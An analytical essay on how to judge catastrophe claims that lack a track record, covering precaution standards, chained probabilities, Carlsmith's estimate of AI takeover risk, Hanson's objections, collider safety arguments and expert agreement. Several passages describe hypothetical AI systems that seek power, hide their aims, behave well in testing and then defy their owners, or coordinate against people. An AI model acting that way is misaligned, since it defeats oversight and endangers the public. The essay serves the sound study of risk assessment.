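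Henry Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, sets out when a society must act promptly against a possible disaster without knowing how probable it is. The possible losses must be massive and the cost of prevention not excessive. Scientists must also have a good understanding of the mechanism that would cause the losses, and must be able to see that the conditions for it to operate are accumulating. Shue calls this combined demand for theory and observation his "anti-paranoia requirement", and a fear supported only by theory doesn't meet it.

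Shue's main example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, did not consider a collapse likely in the twenty-first century. Research published in 2014 found that a collapse had already begun and was irreversible, though it would probably take two or three centuries. The last chance to prevent it had passed before most people knew of the danger. Shue concludes that waiting for a reliable probability can mean losing the chance to act, and he adds that an unknown probability is not necessarily small.

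Shue presents his conditions as sufficient for urgent action but doesn't claim they are necessary. A warning that doesn't meet them might still deserve a research programme.

*Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) sets a lower standard. Hopster asks when a threat counts as a "real possibility", the least that a precautionary measure requires. He argues that a threat must first meet a minimum standard of evidence, however bad it would be, and only then may the size of the harm lower the demand for further proof. Many supporters of precaution say that the worse the feared outcome, the less evidence they need. Without a minimum standard, that rule would admit any fantasy that was dreadful enough, as the floodgates objection predicts. The fear that 5G telephone masts damage people's health fails the minimum standard, he says, because it has no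 credible scientific basis.

Hopster treats a good grasp of the mechanism as one kind of evidence among several. He also lists independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts, historical precedents, and whether the system is a kind that tends to surprise people. A threat could therefore qualify even if parts of its mechanism are not understood. He doesn't quantify the minimum evidence required and admits that the boundary may be vague, but he thinks there are clear cases on either side.

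Rendall (2017) argues in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* that although nearly anything people do could in principle end in catastrophe, they usually have no more reason to fear acting than to fear holding back. Greenhouse gases are different because there is "a well-theorized causal mechanism", along with evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. Rendall thinks a few other threats, notably thermonuclear war, also meet this standard, but for now not scores or hundreds.

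The list stays short only if the comparison requires more than a slight tilt toward one side. Rendall adapts an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which television broadcasts attract visitors from space who might destroy the Earth or save it from something else. It would be a strange coincidence if the two chances were exactly equal. If destruction seems very slightly likelier, should that settle whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*? Rendall finds the question absurd but won't dismiss it, because the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even at odds of about three in a million. This seems to give the alien example too much weight. Compton's colleagues could calculate how heat spreads through air, but nobody can make any such calculation about the visitors. By Rendall's own description, a well-theorised mechanism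 requires more than a vague hunch about which outcome is likelier.

The choice of standard matters for AI. A warning based on power-seeking probably counts as a real possibility in Hopster's sense, because power-seeking is a mechanism that people can study in existing systems. It less clearly meets Shue's standard. AI systems are becoming more capable, so one of the conditions is accumulating, but informed people still dispute how a trained system comes to have goals at all, whereas scientists understand much better how ice melts.

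### From a mechanism to a probability

If a catastrophe needs several things to happen in turn, the steps form a chain, and the probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a step occurs if all the earlier ones have occurred.

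A story's probability falls quickly as it requires more uncertain steps. Five steps with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a story can be more likely false than true even when every step is likely. Five steps at 0.1 each give one in 100,000. A single unlikely step can also make the whole story unlikely. Four steps at 0.8 and one at 0.01 give about 0.004. Many people reportedly miss this, and *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses why they might fail to multiply the probabilities along a chain of events.

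Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to do the calculation for AI. He asked how likely misaligned AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Misaligned AI has objectives that lead it to act in ways people did not intend. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. His argument has six steps.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps |
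|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Building a version that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
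| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

He warns readers against relying on the figure. It varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and then high estimates for every step. He also had doubts about the argument as a whole. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

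The steps are more useful than the product because they show where people disagree. A reader who is now certain of the first step and accepts the other figures would estimate about 8%. One who instead changes only the third step, to 10%, would estimate about 1.3%. Each step also needs different evidence. The first depends on the pace of AI research, and the systems of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on the third and fourth that Carlsmith did not have.

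The fifth step shows what supporting a link involves. Carlsmith doubts that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, would usually lead to the loss of everything. Smaller failures would probably come first, and people would respond by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems outright. People have shown restraint before, since accidents reduced the use of nuclear power and fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. On the other side, AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from the failures, or a system might behave well for years because open defiance was not yet worth the risk. He put the probability of this step at 40%. Another reader might weigh these considerations differently, but would know which ones to assess.

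### Stories that look like mechanisms

Extra detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people within a year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than a thousand people. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. The earthquake made the drownings easier to picture by giving the flood a cause.

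A catastrophe claim with many vivid steps can seem more believable in the same way. The cobalt bomb had a mechanism of sorts, but it failed at the step where the wind had to spread the fallout over the whole globe. Most people who feared the bomb could not have known that, and the clearer steps may have made the weak one seem more plausible to them.

So a listener should ask what evidence supports each step, apart from its place in the story. Quantities help, such as how much fallout reaches the ground and where. It also helps if the people proposing the mechanism can say what would make it fail. Carlsmith gives reasons why each step might be false, which a thriller writer would leave out. These are signs of honest work, but they don't guarantee that the mechanism is right.

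### How the number of steps affects the answer

Multiplying probabilities can also make a real danger look negligible. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, with about a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is a little under 2%. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's method gave him 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

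The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, used this example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He mainly objects that forecasters multiply the wrong numbers. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above the first guess. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that Silver might still have been right to rate Trump's chances low at the outset. Silver's mistake was to think that if Trump got through four stages, he would have only an even chance at each of the last two.

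If one step in a scenario happens, the other steps can become more likely or less likely. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reviewed 22 climate studies and argued that the world could warm by ten or twenty degrees, with a probability that was low but too high to ignore. According to Rendall, Nordhaus replied that a catastrophe would require three improbable things: a climate extremely sensitive to greenhouse gases, extremely high damage, and governments and scientists who stayed complacent despite danger signs. If the climate did prove that sensitive, terrible damage would no longer be surprising, but complacency should become less likely because the danger signs would be very hard to ignore.

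Small errors also accumulate. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that someone who wants an event to seem unlikely can divide it into many parts and slightly underestimate each one. If each of ten steps has a true probability of 0.9, the chain has a probability of 0.35. A forecaster who cautiously gives each step 0.8 will get 0.11, even though each estimate would look reasonable on its own.

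The opposite trick is to list many separate routes to disaster and slightly overestimate the chance of each. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of about 10%, but at 5% each the total is about 40%. People who warn about AI often say that it could destroy humanity in many ways, so this error is at least as tempting to them as the multiple-stage fallacy is to their critics.

Using fewer steps doesn't solve the problem. Zoellner distrusts long arguments because every extra detail is another chance to be wrong, and he asks for one that fits in a sentence or two. His readers answered that much of a long argument is explanation, which can be wrong without undermining the conclusion. One added that leaving necessary steps unstated doesn't make an argument more likely to be right. "AI will be smarter than us, so we will lose control" is short only because it leaves out most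 of the steps in Carlsmith's table.

Carlsmith knew of the danger and reworked his argument into three steps, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already had the first answer in mind and was trying to be consistent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, treating separately the claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training. If an estimate changes a great deal when someone redraws the steps, it probably depends more on the choice of steps than on the evidence.

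A chain's probability also covers only the route it describes. Catastrophe could happen without one of Carlsmith's steps, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He therefore treats the product of his step probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. It is a lower bound only if those probabilities are right.

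### True claims that lacked a mechanism

A filter that requires a mechanism will sometimes reject true claims. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides had moved the continents, but physicists calculated that these forces were far too weak. Most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s, when sea-floor surveys showed new crust spreading outwards from ocean ridges.

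The missing mechanism was only part of the reason most geologists rejected continental drift. By about 1930 Arthur Holmes had suggested a plausible one, that heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust. His suggestion was fairly close to the modern explanation, but few of his colleagues changed their minds.

Handwashing is a more troubling case because people died as a result of the delay in adopting it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a maternity clinic in Vienna, ordered colleagues who came from dissecting corpses to wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The share of the clinic's patients who died fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Semmelweis thought that particles from the corpses had been causing childbed fever, but this did not fit the medical theories of the day, and many doctors dismissed it. Germ theory, which would have explained his results, was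 developed only in the following decades.

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had such cases in mind in 1965, when he listed considerations that help to show whether one thing causes another. He included biological plausibility but warned that scientists cannot insist on it, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a passenger on an emigrant ship to blame his typhus on vermin from the sick, although lice do carry the disease.

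It's easy to make too much of these stories. They are famous because the rejected claim turned out to be true, while most false claims that lacked a mechanism have been forgotten. An advocate who answers every demand for a mechanism by citing Semmelweis repeats the coffee argument, using a neglected truth instead of a false alarm.

Wegener and Semmelweis also had other evidence, Wegener from fossils and Semmelweis from death rates, which amount to a track record. Someone warning of an unprecedented one-shot risk can't produce anything like those death rates, so if she has no mechanism either, she needs some other physical trace or partial result. The person who fears the Giant Pumpkin has none of these, so Semmelweis's case doesn't support that fear.

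The lack of a track record also makes mistakes harder to correct. Doctors who wrongly rejected handwashing could keep counting deaths, and the counts eventually helped show that they were wrong. People who wrongly reject a warning of extinction can't learn from the outcome in this way. This is a reason to use mechanistic plausibility to rank claims and decide how much effort each deserves, and to reopen a low-ranked claim when the science changes, but it doesn't justify acting on warnings that come with no evidence.

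### Robin Hanson's complaint

Robin Hanson accuses those who fear AI of supplying a list of assumptions where they need a supported mechanism. He does not doubt that AI will be powerful. He expects a transition, probably driven by AI and lasting roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months. What he doubts is the sudden takeover, which by his account in *AI risk again* requires all of the following:

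- One small project finds an innovation that makes its AI more powerful than the rest of the world combined.
- The project keeps its rivals from using the innovation in the meantime.
- The system can manage its own enormous internal organisation.
- It is an agent with its own plans, where it might have been a mere tool.
- Its goals looked right in testing but turn out very wrong afterwards.
- Nobody notices this in time to stop it.

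Hanson agrees that the scenario is logically possible and that nothing we know excludes it. He objects to giving it a high probability when it is so far from previous experience. The arrival of humans, farming and industry were the three largest jumps in history, and in each case a large part of the relevant world grew together. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he puts the probability at much less than 1%. He says that advances rarely come in one great leap, that techniques rarely improve abilities across the board, and that one project rarely keeps a powerful technique secret for long. An advance with all three features would be rarer still.

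This is a strong reply to anyone who offers the takeover story as a bare possibility. But the objection to Silver applies here too, because the assumptions support one another. A project with an AI far ahead of everyone else's would have a strong motive to keep its method secret and an unusually capable AI to help it do so. A system clever enough to outdo the world's scientists could presumably organise itself.

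Robin Hanson's confidence in testing is also questionable. He writes that most computer systems today are very well tested, but Heartbleed, a simple programming error in software that protected much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years. An AI that concealed its aims would be harder to catch than an accidental flaw.

Other critics question the appeal to past experience. Suppose someone asks whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity. A sensible person would use the energy the bomb releases to work out how far the damage would reach. She wouldn't argue from the fact that economic transitions have always taken years, even though a bomb that wrecks the economy in minutes would break that trend. She can tell that the trend is irrelevant only because she understands how bombs work. On this view, we need to know something about mechanisms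 before we can extrapolate from history.

The most important reply is that the AI warning does not depend on a sudden takeover. Carlsmith says he relies less than earlier writers on very rapid escalation or on one actor dominating the world. In his fifth step, many systems belonging to many owners could together gain more power than people can take back. Several items on Robin Hanson's list, including the secret innovation, have no counterpart in Carlsmith's argument.

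He also has an answer to the slower story. Company managers already enrich themselves at the expense of owners and customers, and competition keeps the losses tolerable. If AI systems were two or four times harder to control than managers, he thinks people would still grow richer in a fast-growing economy, because each failed venture would be only a small part of it. This answer assumes that the failures stay separate. Carlsmith mentions that copies of a system might coordinate better than groups of humans can, and that even systems with different goals might cooperate against people.

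Robin Hanson mainly doubts the second, third and fifth steps in Carlsmith's table, namely that useful AI will consist of planning agents, that dangerous ones will look safe enough to deploy, and that local failures will add up to a global one. Someone who gave those steps 20%, 10% and 10%, and kept Carlsmith's other figures, would arrive at about 0.08%. Those three percentages are invented to show the size of the gap between the two views, which research could narrow. If many systems passed their owners' tests and then pursued other aims once in use, both men would have to raise their estimates.

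## Coherence with established science

A catastrophe story can specify every step and still include one that the laws of physics don't allow. Coherence with established science is therefore a separate filter, which sorts claims by whether they agree with, contradict or go beyond well-tested theory. The claim that a large asteroid could hit the Earth agrees with it, and astronomers can estimate the chance from observations of asteroids and Newton's laws. A doomsday machine that draws unlimited energy from nothing contradicts the conservation of energy. An alien invasion goes beyond established science, which leaves open whether aliens exist and what they would do.

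Contradicting an established theory counts against a claim only as far as scientists have tested the theory in the relevant conditions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the physics of heat conduction to estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Anyone who thought it was far older seemed to be contradicting physics. But radioactive decay also heats the Earth, and nobody knew about it when Kelvin made his estimates.

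### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes's theorem makes this precise, because the less probable a claim is at the start, the higher the likelihood ratio needed to make it credible.

Suppose a claim contradicts well-tested physics, and a listener gives it a probability of one in a trillion. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises that probability to only about one in a billion. Another claim starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is only ten times more likely if this claim is true raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. The second claim is now about ninety million times more probable than the first, despite having much weaker evidence.

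Advocates of the first claim would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a trillion to bring it to even odds. Four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1,000 each would be enough, since 1,000⁴ is a trillion. But each piece would have to be very reliable, because a laboratory report can't have a ratio above 1,000 if fraud or error produces a false report of this type one time in a thousand.

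A contradiction with well-tested theory can justify giving a claim a probability of one in a trillion, because the claim could then be true only if a great many careful experiments had given misleading results. People often call a claim extraordinary because it is strange or frightening, but neither quality justifies such a low probability, and neither does a lack of precedent. Nobody had seen an atomic explosion before 1945, but physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect one.

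### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Some of those physicists also feared that the heat of the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Such a disaster was unprecedented and could happen only once, so a track record was no help in judging the risk. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, calculations had shown that a nuclear bomb could not create the necessary conditions. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had designed the bomb.

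The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it, so the three physicists compared the energy that the reactions would produce with the energy that the hot air would lose. Electrons in very hot air radiate energy, and most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists pessimistically assumed that every collision caused a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

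The margin of safety narrowed at extremely high temperatures. Reaching those temperatures would have taken bombs much larger than any then under consideration, and in such a large fireball the electrons would also lose energy to the light around them. The physicists checked whether steam from a heated ocean, which would add hydrogen to the air, would increase the danger, and found that it would not do so significantly. They mentioned a remote chance that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

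*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) traces the odds of three in a million that Rendall quotes for this disaster to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, not to their calculation. According to Buck, Arthur Compton said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, couldn't see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading figure at Los Alamos, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

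The physicists argued that the conditions for a runaway reaction could not arise, so they could reject the fear of ignition without giving it a probability. The argument didn't completely reassure everyone. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, watched the first test in July 1945 and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

### Strangelets and the cosmic-ray argument

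Particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light, later raised similar fears. One concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, but some physicists had speculated that matter that also contained strange quarks might be more stable. The fear was that the collider might create a small clump of this matter, called a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positively charged, and might absorb them until it had consumed the Earth.

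This would happen only if strange matter were stable, negatively charged strangelets could last long enough, and RHIC could make them. According to Kent, physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against all three convincing. But they understand strange matter poorly, so they also looked for evidence that relied less on theory.

The cosmic-ray argument replaces the missing human track record with a natural one. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have been colliding with the Moon, the Earth and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions created killer strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist.

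The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so the debris flies off at high speed, whereas two collider beams meet head-on and can leave debris that hardly moves. Slow debris would have more time to react with the matter around it. One team considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and eventually end up inside stars, which would then explode. The team calculated from the number of observed stellar explosions that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year.

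### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The next fear was that a collider would create a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists kept changing their reasons for dismissing it. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN was building, might do so if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. When a respected theorist questioned Hawking radiation in 2004, CERN commissioned further work.

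In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) still thought that the black holes would evaporate. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would protect these black holes. Each should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They then considered what would follow if the black holes did not evaporate.

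Most black holes made in LHC or cosmic-ray collisions would start with an electric charge. A charged one made by a cosmic ray would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so if charged black holes were stable and dangerous, neither body should have survived. Neutral black holes are harder to rule out this way, because those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while some made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. But a black hole would lose its charge by a process that depends on the same quantum principles as evaporation, so it would be odd for one to become neutral and then fail to evaporate.

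Giddings and Mangano then assumed that this odd case was real. How fast the black hole would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions change the strength of gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer to grow than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays should create black holes that get stuck in very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, and destroy them, but astronomers have observed such stars that are more than a billion years old. Together, the two arguments cover every possible distance, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

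The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disagreed, and according to Johnson the two physicists had answered only some of his points by the time the LHC was about to start. The LHC has since run for years without harming anyone, but this is little evidence about the slow-growing black holes in dispute. Johnson reports that if space had just one extra dimension, a black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth. The old stars are much better evidence. Physicists also have to recheck the argument for more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did so for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy, and excluded the production of stable charged black holes.

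### The lawsuits

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued American agencies and CERN to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed their claim against the agencies. Wagner appealed and lost. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the appeal ruling, in which the judges held that he had to show a "credible threat of harm" and had alleged only "potential adverse consequences". Wagner would have lost even if he had proved the danger because, as the judges also pointed out, the US government did not control CERN, so a judgment against the government would not stop the collider.

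Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected a similar complaint because the woman who brought it had not substantiated her claim. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". They added that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger in the experiments.

These cases are evidence against the prediction that doomsday claims will overwhelm institutions without track-record tests. Both courts disposed of such a claim without needing to count failed prophecies. The German judges asked for a mechanism and looked at what scientists thought.

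But the judges relied on physicists, and Johnson doubts that the physicists were impartial. About half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, and all five members of the LHC safety group came from its theory division. CERN's chief science officer told a journalist that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. John Ellis, who worked on one of the safety reports, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter, which is reasonable if the argument is sound. Johnson does not conclude that the LHC is dangerous. He proposes that judges who can't check the physics should examine the scientists' organisation and incentives, and should be warier of long safety arguments than short ones, because each extra step leaves more room for biased judgement. They could also compare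 what the scientists say in court with what they say about the same physics elsewhere.

### Kent's criticism of the safety assessments

Kent accepts that RHIC poses precisely zero risk if current theory is correct. He objects to what the assessors claimed the cosmic-ray evidence shows on its own. That evidence sets an upper limit on the risk but doesn't show how far below it the true risk lies. Anyone relying on the limit alone has to ask whether a risk that high would be acceptable.

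One team's main limit on the risk of catastrophe was two in a hundred million over RHIC's ten-year life. With a world population of about six billion, this allowed an expected loss of up to 120 lives. Kent thinks nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A second team's most cautious limit was one in 100,000, which allowed an expected loss of 60,000 lives.

The second team originally published a limit of about one in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". The team withdrew this description after Kent complained, but, as he understands it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper.

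Kent later guessed how the mistake had happened. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have created about 10,000 killer strangelets on the Moon by now. The probability that the Moon had escaped them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹, or about 37%. So the Moon's survival practically rules out a large risk but is only weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

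British policy on nuclear waste aims to keep the risk of serious harm below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent scales this up to the whole population and arrives at a limit well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or well below 10⁻²² if future generations count. Some people involved in collider policy preferred to accept any risk smaller than that of a large asteroid impact. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would not be excused by the fact that many more die of natural causes.

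His limits are so strict that the cosmic-ray evidence for RHIC's safety could not meet them. Only the theoretical arguments could, and relying on those requires enormous confidence that they contain no mistakes.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that such confidence is rarely justified. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really calculate its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is not. Then:

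P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 0.1% chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of error then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure and makes up almost all of the total risk.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than 0.1%. One statistical model of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. One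 of the RHIC safety arguments had about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. In 2015, after Johnson asked about it, Kent corrected one of the limits quoted in his own paper, which had been off by a factor of two.

Several independent arguments are safer than one, because all of them would have to fail to leave the conclusion unsupported. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for supplying three, based on evaporation, electric charge and old stars. The first two are not fully independent, since both rely on the same quantum principles. The evidence from stars therefore adds more protection than a second argument from quantum theory would.

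P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, is the hardest term to estimate. Suppose society would tolerate up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues calculate that P(X | ¬A) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think it would be bold to assume this without a further argument. This seems too pessimistic, because finding a mistake in a proof of safety only returns the reader to whatever probability seemed reasonable without the proof. For the LHC that probability was already low, because the disaster requires extra dimensions of a suitable size and black holes that neither evaporate nor keep their charge. The worry would be more serious if the flaw were in the theory of evaporation.

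Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not admit every doomsday claim, even though any argument against one could be wrong. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping a pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This is Hansson's test of alternative causes. A collider that creates conditions nobody has produced before is different, because there is a specific reason to connect it with the disaster.

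They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, a 10% chance that the right answer is one in a million brings the total to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### Where AI claims fall

No established theory lets scientists calculate the risk from AI in the way nuclear physics let them calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by comparing AI with asteroids. Asteroid impacts are purely physical, so scientists can estimate how often they happen and, partly from nuclear tests, how much damage they would do. The risk from AI depends on how technology develops and how people govern it, which nobody knows how to model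 in this way. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than those about asteroids, and the predictions don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

Claims of AI catastrophe go beyond established theory, as critics say, but they don't contradict it. No known law of physics or computer science prevents machines from outperforming people at planning, persuasion or research. Human brains are physical systems that do these things, and nothing suggests that they do them as well as any physical system could. So there is no basis for treating AI catastrophe like a perpetual motion machine and starting from a probability of one in a trillion. But the lack of a contradiction doesn't support a figure of 10% either, since an alien invasion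 wouldn't contradict science either.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from ordinary risks only in degree. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986, although they had no large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reply to anyone who demands the kind of calculation made for asteroid impacts before discussing AI at all. But the difference in degree is large. The Challenger engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights and knew that rubber stiffens in the cold, but there are no earlier AI takeovers to study.

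The lack of a theory also weakens confident claims on the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They might answer that governments need a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone, but that principle doesn't show which policy is safer.

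The flawed-argument formula has a similar effect on extreme estimates. Suppose someone calculates a 0.08% chance of AI catastrophe from a chain of steps, but accepts a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case they would say 5%. The combined estimate is about 0.6%, roughly seven times higher. With the same doubts, someone who had calculated a 99% chance of doom should come down to about 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so these adjustments are guesses. They are, but leaving out the adjustment treats the chance of error as zero, which is also a guess.

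Coherence with science can still rule out particular AI stories. If a story requires a machine to send signals faster than light, or to read a message encrypted with a perfectly random key that nobody has reused or stolen, readers can reject it without knowing anything about the machine's goals. But the storyteller can usually remove the impossible step and keep the rest. None of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument requires anything impossible.

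The filter also can't rank the many claims that go beyond established theory. Scientists can check parts of some of these claims, such as those about mirror life, hypothetical bacteria made from mirror images of natural molecules. The theory of strangelets was incomplete, so physicists pointed to the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions similar to those in particle colliders. Nobody has found similar natural evidence about the risks of advanced AI.

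## How far agreement among experts can replace a track record

When neither past cases nor a tested theory can settle a question, people usually turn to those who know the subject best. The German judges did so when they noted that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger in the LHC. Expert convergence is the third filter proposed in place of a track record. A catastrophe claim passes it if people with relevant knowledge agree that the danger is real and reached their views at least partly independently. AI is hard to judge by this filter because, although many informed people take the danger seriously, their estimates of its probability range from about one in a million to more than one in three.

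### What agreement must include

Agreement among experts supports a claim only if they would probably have disagreed had it been false. That depends first on what they know. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader contrasted pilots with professional stock pickers. Passengers should trust pilots because they land planes safely all the time. Stock pickers know far more about the market than most people, yet their picks do no better than chance. AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but that doesn't make them experts on how governments would respond to a dangerous one, and arguments like Carlsmith's depend heavily on that response.

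Experts also have to reach their views at least partly independently. Suppose each of five experts is twice as likely to raise the alarm over a real danger as over a false one. Five alarms multiply the odds of danger by 2⁵, or 32, if the experts worked separately, but only by 2 if four of them are repeating what the fifth told them. Complete independence is too much to require, since experts in any field read the same papers.

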